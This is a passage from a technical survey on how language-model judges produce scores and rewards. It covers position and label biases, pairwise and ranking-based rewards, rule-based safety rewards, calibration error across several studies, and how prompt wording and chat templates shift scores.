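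When a model's interface returns no token probabilities, Kwok and colleagues give its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and take the grade probabilities from Gemini. With GPT-5.5 as the reasoning model, accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades. Because the two results differ in both scoring model and scoring method, comparing them cannot isolate the benefit of the probabilities.

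### Comparing two answers in both orders

A pairwise judge's normalised probability of "A" often depends on which answer comes first. Let $p_{12}$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer 1 when answer 1 comes first, and $p_{21}$ the probability that it prefers answer 2 when answer 2 comes first. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines position bias as a difference between $p_{12}$ and $1 - p_{21}$, and recommends judging the pair in both orders. The averaged preference for answer 1 is then

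$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_{12} + (1 - p_{21})\big]$$

Suppose the judge prefers answer 1 with probability 0.80 when answer 1 comes first, and prefers answer 2 with probability 0.60 when answer 2 comes first. The judge favors whichever answer comes first, but averaging answer 1's probability over the two orders (0.80 and 0.40) gives 0.60, a mild preference for answer 1.

If position adds a constant to the log-odds margin, averaging the two probabilities gives the right winner, the same one as averaging the margins, but pulls the result towards 0.5. In the example, the margins in favour of answer 1 are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. With the same underlying preference and a position effect of 4, the averaged probability would be only 0.51.

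Swapping the order of the answers does not correct preferences that depend on the answers themselves rather than their position. The same paper lists preferences for longer answers and for the judge's own answers, and warns that training on the length preference can make replies needlessly long.

### Soft preference labels

*Constitutional AI*, which used soft labels from a language model, was an early example of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with a model's probability.

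Position bias in the labels carries over to the reward model. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the label, so the single-order label of 0.80 would train the model toward a gap of 1.39, while the averaged label of 0.60 gives a gap of 0.41. With a hard label of 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

The review reports that RLAIF can match training on human feedback in summarisation and dialogue, but warns that bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort what the policy learns. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that AI preferences agreed closely with people's for some categories of prompt but had notable deficiencies for others.

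*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also includes a direct variant that prompts a language model for reward scores during training. An expected grade can serve as this reward, which removes the need for paired comparisons and a separate reward model.

### From a comparison to a reward

Policy-gradient training needs a score for each answer, but a pairwise probability depends on both answers being compared. The same answer might be preferred to a weak answer with probability 0.95 and to a strong one with probability 0.30.

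One solution is to compare every answer with the same reference answer. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, show how this relates to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the preference probability is the sigmoid of the difference between two scores. Inverting that relationship gives

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{p(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}{1 - p(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}$$

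where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. An answer that beats the reference with probability 0.80 gets a reward of 1.39, and one that beats it with probability 0.60 gets 0.41. The reference's own score is the same for every answer to the question, so GRPO removes it along with the mean.

The two rewards also imply a probability of 0.73 that the first answer beats the second. A judge that compares the two answers directly may give a very different probability, because its preferences need not fit a single set of scores. Log-odds also change quickly when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising the probability from 0.990 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the reward, slightly more than raising it from 0.50 to 0.90.

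Mahan and colleagues tested how well such judges choose between answers, but did not train a policy on the rewards. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict which of two answers was labelled better in the training data, either immediately or after reasoning, and took the majority vote of 32 samples. Before fine-tuning, the model was right on 52.3% of general pairs without reasoning and 67.8% with it. After training on similar pairs, the judge without reasoning, the best reasoning judge and a discriminative reward model all reached about 73% to 74%.

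The differences were larger on unfamiliar data. When the training data covered mathematics, code and logic, the best reasoning judge scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The judge trained without reasoning scored 70.8%, and the discriminative model did worse than chance. The reasoning judge had been trained on its own rationales to favour those that led to the right choice over those that led to the wrong one.

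### Rewards from rankings

A single reference answer gives little information if every new answer clearly beats it. Wang and colleagues, whose *RRC* supplied the two requirements for a training reward, argue that this wastes the judge's ability to compare. Their method, Ranking-Based Reward Construction, discards the probabilities and counts wins. In the version without outside references, the judge compares every pair among the $m$ answers in a group, and each answer earns

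$$r(x, o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

where the indicator is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the experiments. Four consistently ranked answers have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so their rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and their GRPO advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

If the preferences among three answers form a cycle, each answer wins once and the group provides no signal. Wang and colleagues therefore have the judge vote several times on each pair and choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose the first answer beats the second by 8 votes to 0, the second beats the third by 7 to 1, and the third beats the first by 5 to 3. The chosen ranking is then first, second, third, which reverses only the 5–3 result.

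In a complete ranking without ties, win counts are always evenly spaced, so they cannot reflect differences in quality. Four nearly identical answers get the same advantages as four very different ones. This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who maintain that win counts do reflect such differences.

The second version of the method avoids this by comparing answers with a fixed set of anchors, written by a reference model before training. If four answers beat 7, 6, 2 and 0 of eight anchors, their advantages are +1.14, +0.79, −0.61 and −1.31. The step between the second and third answers is large because four anchors lie between them. Fixed anchors also keep the standard of comparison constant as the policy improves, but if all the policy's answers came to beat every anchor, they would again get equal rewards.

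The table shows scores after training Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards, all from 8-billion-parameter reward models. The trained model reasoned before it answered. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test open-ended replies, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
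| Discriminative model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Same, judge without reasoning | 35.1 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Wins over the other answers | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins over anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Counting wins takes more comparisons than using one reference, so Wang and colleagues also gave the probability reward an equal number of judge calls. With 3-billion-parameter judges, averaging the probabilities from many rationales scored 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.4 for a single rationale and 36.4 for counting wins over the other answers. Comparing an answer with several others thus seems to help more than judging it repeatedly against the same reference. On MATH-500 the advantage was small, 45.6 against 44.8.

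For $m$ answers, using anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs only if there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$ anchors, although the paper presents anchors as the version that needs less computation. The main experiments use eight answers and eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 28. Even so, the paper reports that training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 hours with all pairs.

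A ranking can use the judge's probabilities instead of only counting wins. Kwok and colleagues convert each pair of rewards into a preference, $\sigma(R_i - R_j)$, and add up each candidate's preferences. Since both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the preferences range only from 0.27 to 0.73, so they are not calibrated chances of being better. To save comparisons, the method first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each candidate appears once first and once second. It then compares every candidate with the $k$ leaders. For 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes at most 74 comparisons instead of 190. On Terminal-Bench V2, the method selected a correct trajectory 66.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% using all pairs and 52.6% for a single attempt.

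Adding the tournament score as an extra reward in GRPO training on MATH let Qwen3 8B reach a given accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. The score can distinguish between answers even when all of them are wrong, a case in which a plain correctness reward provides no signal.

### One verdict per criterion

A developer can also break a judgment into several Yes/No questions. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) does this with propositions about a reply, such as that it contains judgmental language criticising the user's request. A grader model reads a description of the policy and some worked examples, with instructions to print only "yes" or "no", and its probability for each proposition becomes one input to the reward. A weighted sum combines them:

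$$R = \sum_{k} w_k\, s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the probability that proposition $k$ is true. Negative weights penalise undesirable features.

Suppose a reply to a dangerous request should decline it, and the criteria have weights of 1 for declining and −0.5 for judgmental language. A polite refusal with probabilities of 0.95 for declining and 0.05 for judgmental language scores 0.925. A scolding refusal with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.70 scores 0.63, and a reply that complies, with 0.02 for both, scores 0.01.

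The weights must rank replies in the intended order. The OpenAI paper uses rules that classify replies as ideal, less good or unacceptable. Suppose a judgmental refusal counts as less good and compliance as unacceptable. A weight of −1.5 for judgmental language would then be a mistake, because a refusal that was certainly judgmental would score −0.5, below compliance at 0. The paper also found the choice of grader highly influential, and used a model trained only to be helpful, which was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

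### What correlated criteria do to the sum

When several criteria measure nearly the same quality, that quality gets extra weight in the average. Suppose a judge scores whether an answer is correct, accurate, free of factual errors and concise, with equal weights. Answer X scores 0.9 on each of the first three and 0.2 on conciseness, for an average of 0.725. Answer Y scores 0.6 on each of the first three and 0.9 on conciseness, for an average of 0.675. X wins because accuracy counts three times. If a single question covered accuracy, Y would win by 0.75 to 0.55.

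Correlation also limits how much noise an average can remove. If each of $n$ criterion scores has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

Averaging ten criteria with independent errors reduces the variance to a tenth of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of that value, about the same as with 1.8 independent criteria, and adding more criteria cannot bring it below half. Such correlations are likely when one judge answers every question about the same text, since a persuasive mistake can raise several scores at once.

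The three criteria in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* seem to be an example. They are that the trajectory meets the task's requirements, that its output has the expected format and that the logs are free of errors. Each criterion alone was right on 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs, and their average was right on 78.3%. If their errors had been independent, even a majority vote among the three would have been right about 85% of the time.

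Summing the probabilities for each criterion doesn't give the probability that an answer meets all of them. If two calibrated scores are both 0.8, the chance that an answer meets both criteria is 0.64 if the criteria are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 depending on their correlation. A developer who needs an answer to meet both can ask the judge about them in a single question.

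## Whether the scores match how often answers are right

Researchers measure calibration by comparing a judge's scores with reference labels, so the result depends on what those labels count as right. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whether products in an Indian shopping app were relevant to customers' queries. Its scores averaged 74.9%. People who checked the top four results for 100 queries found 61.1% relevant if partial matches counted as irrelevant, and 93.0% if they counted as relevant. Sonnet's average was about 14 percentage points too high by the first standard and 18 too low by the second, which is the one it was instructed to use. An undisclosed baseline obscures the paper's true business figures, but this should leave the gaps roughly intact.

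Correctness in mathematics and code is a firmer standard than human preference, which varies from person to person. If the labels come from a stronger model, a low calibration error means only that the judge can predict that model's decisions. When a solution is unfinished, even an objective standard depends on which model completes it, since a strong model may succeed from a starting point where a weak one fails.

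### Token probabilities of prompted judges

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares two ways of getting a probability from a prompted judge on 490 pairs of chatbot replies. The first normalises the judge's probabilities of "A" and "B" at temperature 1. The second uses the number the judge prints when prompted for the probability that reply A is better. The table sorts each kind of score into five bins and shows how often A was better in each bin, according to the reference labels.

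| Score range | Token probability: mean score | A better | Stated probability: mean score | A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The mean error over the five bins was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. In the top bin, the token probabilities averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of pairs.

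The 0.27 probably understates the miscalibration because it weights every bin equally. ECE weights each bin by its number of pairs, and most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. If each of the two outer bins held 45% of the pairs and the other three shared the rest equally, the ECE would be 0.32. The observed win rates in the middle bins may also be very noisy. With 20 pairs in a bin, for example, the standard error would be about 0.11.

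Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found even larger errors on JudgeBench. This test has 350 difficult pairs from mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, each with one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong. The study covers 14 models and three measures of confidence:

- the normalised token probability of the chosen label, for eight of the models;
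- the share of ten verdicts, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, that agree with the majority;
- a number from 0 to 100 that the judge prints with its verdict.

The table shows the eight models with results for all three. The accuracies come from the token-probability runs.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, ten verdicts | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
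| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 48% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 28% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 23% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

For most of these judges, the ECE of the token probabilities is only a little below the error rate. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and 0.99 for DeepSeek-V3, so these judges seem to have been nearly certain of almost every verdict, right or wrong. Only DeepSeek-R1 had a Brier score better than 0.25, which a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

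Accepting only high-confidence verdicts would not have helped the weaker judges. Tian and colleagues propose a measure, the TH-Score, that covers only verdicts with very high or very low confidence. Token confidence in the chosen label can't fall below 0.5, so here the TH-Score covers only verdicts with confidence above 0.9. It was negative for four of the eight models, which means that fewer than half of those models' verdicts above 0.9 were right.

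Some of the accuracies are hard to interpret. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 23% of pairs, though guessing would be right on half, and Tian and colleagues do not explain why. They may have shown the judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors, or they may have counted unusable replies as wrong. Either rule would inflate the ECE, because even a confidence of 0.5 on every pair would then give Mistral-Nemo an ECE of 0.27. The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are easier to trust.

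When judges choose a grade, they also often put nearly all the probability on one option. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 5,717 answers to questions about images. One person had rated each answer from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Grade matches the human's | Within one grade | Top grade has probability above 0.99 | Above 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 32.2% | 75.1% | 25.6% | 6.6% |
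| Phi-4 15B | 34.2% | 76.1% | 43.0% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 70.3% | 83.0% | 77.4% |

Kumar and colleagues do not report an ECE, but the table limits how well calibrated Gemini could be. Gemini gave a near-certain grade to 83% of answers. Even if every grade that matched the human rating were in this group, fewer than 39% of the group would match. However, one person's rating is a poor standard for an exact match, since a second person might have chosen a neighbouring grade.

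### Stated probabilities and what their advantage means

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability for six of the eight models in Tian and colleagues' table, all except DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Nemo. Together with Landesberg's result, this suggests that stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probability. But it is still far from reliable. For example, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.26, and when Landesberg asked a judge for 95% confidence intervals around its scores, only 74% of the intervals contained the reference label.

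Much of the advantage of stated confidence may come from giving lower numbers for all verdicts. Accuracy plus ECE is about 0.90 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence and 0.98 for its token probabilities, and this difference of 0.08 equals the difference between the two ECEs. A judge that always printed 90 would get this benefit without being able to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Tian and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would show whether stated confidence also ranks verdicts better.

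Landesberg's bins give some evidence that stated probabilities separate pairs where A is better from pairs where it isn't more clearly than token probabilities do. From the lowest bin to the highest, the rate at which A was better rose from 0.12 to 0.76 for stated probabilities, but only from 0.31 to 0.61 for token probabilities. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judge may have stated extreme probabilities only for easy pairs. Without the number of pairs in each bin, we can't tell how much this matters.

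The reason for the difference is also unclear. Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability makes the judge deliberate about its uncertainty, whereas a judge that must print "A" or "B" is very confident even when wrong. But when asked for a probability, the judge is told to give a single number with no explanation, so its reply contains no deliberation. The judge may instead have learned from human writing which numbers people use for close calls, and it can assign a very high probability to printing 0.7 in such cases.

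*PRECISE* gives a more favourable account of calibration, but it too uses stated confidence. Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote their reasoning, then a verdict, and then one of six phrases from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". A program mapped these phrases to numbers from 0.5 to 1 and subtracted the number from 1 if the verdict was "Irrelevant". Divekar and Majumder call both models well calibrated because most relevant products scored at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones at most 0.4. Jina Turbo, a search model with a numerical output, did worse because it gave many relevant products low scores.

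This evidence shows only that the scores separate relevant products from irrelevant ones, which concerns ranking more than calibration. The test was also easier than real search because it left out substitutes and accessories, keeping only exact matches and irrelevant products. If a judge is calibrated on a set of answers, its average score equals the share of right answers in that set. Even after a fitted correction, Sonnet's average score on this test was a significantly biased estimate of the share of relevant products.

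### Agreement across questions and within them

Scores can also follow the reference labels fairly well overall without helping a program choose between answers. In a separate experiment, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 printed a whole number from 0 to 100, so the results apply to printed scores, not token probabilities. Landesberg used the quality scores released with the replies as given for the reference labels.

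Across all replies, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels. Within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average score and average label, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels. As with the pooled AUROC described earlier, agreement about which prompts have good replies raises the overall correlation but doesn't help best-of-four choose among replies to the same prompt.

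GPT-5 also gave only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of comparisons between replies to the same prompt were ties. Choosing the reply with the highest score, with ties broken at random, found the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. The improvement in quality over random choice was 21.0% of what always choosing the best reply would have given, a measure that Landesberg calls recovery.

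An expected grade computed from token probabilities would break most of these ties, but it might not improve selection much. Landesberg calculated that going from 20 levels to a continuous scale would raise recovery only from 54.9% to 57.6% if the noise in the judge's assessments stayed the same. By that estimate, GPT-5's limited ability to identify the better reply matters more than the coarse scale.

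Pairwise judging had mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which reply was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when Landesberg compared all pairs among four replies, pairwise judging had lower recovery than separate scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6% against 79.8% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

The problem remained when the labels were objective. On 512 mathematics prompts with 32 answers each, labelled by whether the final answer was correct, the scores' correlation with the labels was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and selecting by score recovered 30% of the possible improvement. In the most extreme case, where the labels came from a stronger model, GPT-4.1-nano's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with GPT-5.2's, but selecting answers by GPT-4.1-nano's scores recovered only 2% of the possible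 improvement.

The same caution applies to the title of Kumar and colleagues' study, *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*. The judges' scores correlated modestly with human ratings, at between 0.30 and 0.46. These correlations pool answers to different questions about different images, so they do not show that the judges could pick the best of several answers to one question.

Kumar and colleagues measured how precise the grades were by using half of the human ratings to fit prediction intervals that should contain about 90% of new ratings. For LLaVA-Critic, the average interval was 3.05 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. The width ranged from 2.08 for questions about the beauty of images to 3.50 for infographics.

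Wide intervals sometimes came with better ranking. Questions about charts had the highest correlation of the 14 tasks, 0.51, but an interval width of 3.08. Questions about images from Wikipedia had a correlation of 0.16 and a narrower interval width of 2.38. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge can order answers correctly while giving unreliable grades. Differences in how much human ratings vary within each task may also contribute. If nearly all answers in a task have similar human ratings, a narrow interval can cover most of those ratings even when the judge ranks the answers badly. More varied ratings tend to raise the correlation and widen the intervals.

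### Trained verifiers and unfinished solutions

The judges above are general models working from a prompt, except for LLaVA-Critic, which was trained to evaluate answers about images. Process reward models are verifiers trained to rate each step of a solution. Their scores can come from the probabilities of label words or from a separate numerical output. With perfect training, a score of 0.8 after a step would mean that 80% of attempts to continue from there reach the right answer.

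In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested two process reward models, Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM, by having language models complete partial solutions many times and comparing the reward models' scores with how often the completions succeeded. The problems came from MATH500 and the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. Both reward models tended to overestimate the chance of success, especially when a weaker model wrote the solutions or the problems were hard. In some cases the error was close to 1, meaning the reward model was almost certain of success where nearly every attempt failed. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) also report frequent overestimates and poor calibration in *Distributional Process Reward Models*.

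Some of this error is not the verifier's fault. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score after a step, $q_1$ the success rate of the model that produced the training labels, and $q_2$ the success rate of the model that will finish the solution in use. Then

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

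Suppose the score is 0.80, the model behind the labels succeeds 75% of the time, and a weaker model succeeds 40% of the time. For the weaker model, the score is too high by 0.40. Of that error, 0.05 comes from the verifier's failure to match its training labels and 0.35 comes from the change of model, about which the verifier has no information.

Qiao and colleagues measured both parts with a verifier for problems that include images. The verifier's output was a number, so the results are indirect evidence about verdict tokens. Its errors were centred on zero on new problems from a dataset it had trained on, when the completions came from the same model as in training. The errors were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of the training data. When a weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, wrote the completions, the scores were too high on average even on a familiar dataset, and more so on an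 unfamiliar one. Each success rate in the tests with the weaker model came from 16 completions, so it has a standard error of up to 0.125. That adds scatter to the errors but cannot explain why the scores were too high on average.

Overestimates don't matter for best-of-N as long as the order is right, but they do when a program uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

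$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a score of 0.5 calls for 5 attempts. If the true rate is 0.1, those 5 attempts have only a 41% chance of including a success, and reaching 95% would take 29.

The second part of the error disappears for finished answers, because a complete solution is right or wrong whichever model wrote it. The changes in base rate and in the kinds of mistakes discussed earlier can still affect a verifier for these answers. For verdict tokens, these process reward results therefore suggest only that training on correctness can produce scores that are right on average for familiar data, but that the calibration may not carry over to new problems or a new policy.

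### Why the measured errors differ

Test difficulty accounts for much of the variation. A judge whose confidence is always 0.97 has an ECE of 0.07 on a test where it is right 90% of the time, and an ECE of 0.47 on one where it is right half the time. JudgeBench consists of pairs that are hard to tell apart, so judges that are nearly always certain have an especially high ECE on it.

Noisy labels can make a calibrated judge look overconfident. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, independently of the score, answers with a true probability of $s$ will appear to be right at a rate of

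$$s(1-\varepsilon) + (1-s)\,\varepsilon$$

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.98 would match the labels only 88% of the time. For label errors to explain the 61% observed in Landesberg's top bin, about 39% of the labels would have to be wrong. But then no bin could have an observed rate below 0.39 or above 0.61, and the bins for the stated probabilities had observed rates as low as 0.12 and as high as 0.76. Label noise could explain the result only if it were concentrated in the pairs with the most extreme token probabilities.

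Labels may matter more in Kumar and colleagues' study. They repeated the test on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with ratings averaged across several people. LLaVA-Critic's grade matched the human one 80.9% of the time, up from 32.2%, and its intervals shrank from 3.05 points to 0.68. But Polaris also has a single, simpler task, so the improvement could come from cleaner labels, easier judging or both. Results also depend on the judge. Phi-4, a general model twice the size of LLaVA-Critic, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the Polaris ratings, compared with 0.91 for LLaVA-Critic.

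Radharapu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.224 on JudgeBench for a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, while Tian and colleagues' newer study measured 0.54 for Llama-3.3-70B. Both studies sampled ten verdicts per pair at the same temperature, but the results may differ because Radharapu and colleagues' judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Tian and colleagues' prompt asks for the chosen answer and then an explanation, so a model without built-in reasoning has to choose before it reasons.

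A comparison within Tian and colleagues' own results supports the same conclusion. R1-Distill-Llama, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, had an ECE of 0.15 over ten verdicts and was right on 72% of pairs, while Llama-3.3-70B had an ECE of about 0.54 and was right on 43%. Higher accuracy explains only part of the reasoning model's lower ECE. Mean confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, which was 0.87 for the reasoning model and 0.97 for the other, so the reasoning model's ten verdicts must have disagreed more often. General preference training is another likely source of overconfidence, as the earlier comparison of pretrained and tuned models showed, but none of the studies in this section tested the same judge before and after such training.

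The choice of bins has the least effect on the ECE when the errors are large. Tian and colleagues also computed an adaptive calibration error, which uses a different binning rule, and for token probabilities it never differed from the ECE by more than 0.003. When scores are too high in every bin, redrawing the bins changes little because there are no errors in the opposite direction to cancel them. Chance matters more when the ECE is small. With 350 pairs spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, so DeepSeek-R1's 0.07 may be partly noise.

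## How wording, templates and decoding settings move the score

A calibration error measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Rewording the prompt, swapping the label words or changing the software can change a judge's score even when the answer being judged stays the same. How much this matters depends mostly on whether every answer's score changes in the same way.

### Constant and answer-dependent shifts

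Suppose a new prompt adds 1 to the log-odds margin of every answer.

| Score, old prompt | Margin, old prompt | Margin, new prompt | Score, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.94 | 0.98 |

The order stays the same, so best-of-N returns the same answer. But a fixed cut-off of 0.9 accepts one of these five answers under the old prompt and two under the new one.

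Now suppose the new prompt adds 1 to the log-odds only for answers that contain bullet points. If the answer at 0.70 has them and the answer at 0.80 doesn't, the first rises to 0.86 and overtakes the second.

Most real changes probably do some of both. One way to write the margin of answer $i$ under prompt $p$ is

$$m_{ip} = a_i + b_p + e_{ip}$$

where $a_i$ is the answer's average margin over many prompts, $b_p$ is the prompt's constant shift and $e_{ip}$ is the part that depends on both. Only $e_{ip}$ can change the order. If it varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.5, two answers whose average margins differ by 1 swap places under about 8% of prompts. If their averages differ by only 0.2, they swap under 39%.

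A shift can also be the same for every answer to a question but differ between questions. Best-of-N is again unaffected, but the pooled AUROC and the share of answers that pass a cut-off can change.

To separate these parts, a developer has to score the same answers under every prompt. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this for pairwise judges. It measures verdict-token log-probabilities under six conditions, combining two answer orders with three rubrics (the instructions that define a good answer). One rubric rejects any answer with a material error. This changes the standard as well as the wording, so a shift under that rubric is not necessarily a fault.

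### Label words and option letters

A model can give a token such as "A" extra probability whatever the token stands for. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models for this. On 1,000 MMLU questions whose right answers were spread evenly over four letters, LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every right answer to A raised its MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

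"A" is normally also the first option, so the cause could be the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues tested this by shuffling the letters, so that "A" could label any position, and by removing the letters altogether. They measured the imbalance as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, shuffling the letters reduced it only from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points, while removing them reduced it to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main cause for this model, although some other models, including LLaMA 30B, still had a clear position bias without them. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled did not help, and having it reason before answering helped only a little.

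Zheng and colleagues model the probability of a letter as proportional to a prior preference for that letter times the model's belief in the option behind it. If option 1 carries the letter A and option 2 the letter B, taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \log\frac{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{A})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{B})} + \log\frac{P_{\text{belief}}(1)}{P_{\text{belief}}(2)}$$

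The preference for a label shifts the margin by a constant as long as the prior does not depend on the options. In pointwise judging, "Yes" is the favourable label for every answer, so a preference for "Yes" raises every margin equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. In pairwise judging, the shift helps whichever answer is labelled A. If the shift is 1 and the judge is otherwise undecided, the answer labelled A gets a probability of 0.73 whichever answer it is, so programs average over both orders. The large swings in multiple-choice accuracy therefore overstate the risk for a Yes/No judge that scores one answer at a time.

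Letter preferences also depend on the rest of the prompt. LLaMA 30B tended to avoid C when the prompt had no worked examples but favoured it when there were five. *My Answer is C* found a stronger effect when a prompt for survey questions included a sample question with the line "Answer: C". By first-token probability, Llama 2 70B then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to start with a single letter. Developers should therefore use the same worked examples for every answer they want to compare.

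Some label words also separate good answers from bad ones better than others. Chen and colleagues chose "True" for their robot rewards partly because its average probability differed most between successful and failed recordings. This criterion favours common tokens. A rise from 0.30 to 0.60 is a larger difference than a rise from 0.01 to 0.05, although the first is a doubling and the second a fivefold increase. Comparing the words' AUROC directly would show which one ranks recordings best.

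Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the task description itself instead of a label word, but this worked less well. They suspect that the model assigns a high probability to the name of any object in the video, so the word "apple" is likely whenever an apple appears, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

### Chat templates and leading spaces

Chen and colleagues normally leave out the chat template, so the model continues a text that ends in "The answer is:". They then added the template and measured how well the scores followed frame order in successful recordings. The table gives the rank correlation between score and time.

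| Robot | Qwen3-VL 8B, no template | With template | Molmo2 8B, no template | With template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed YAM | 0.947 | 0.269 | 0.570 | 0.408 |
| Franka | 0.943 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.615 |
| One-armed YAM | 0.946 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.546 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.523 |

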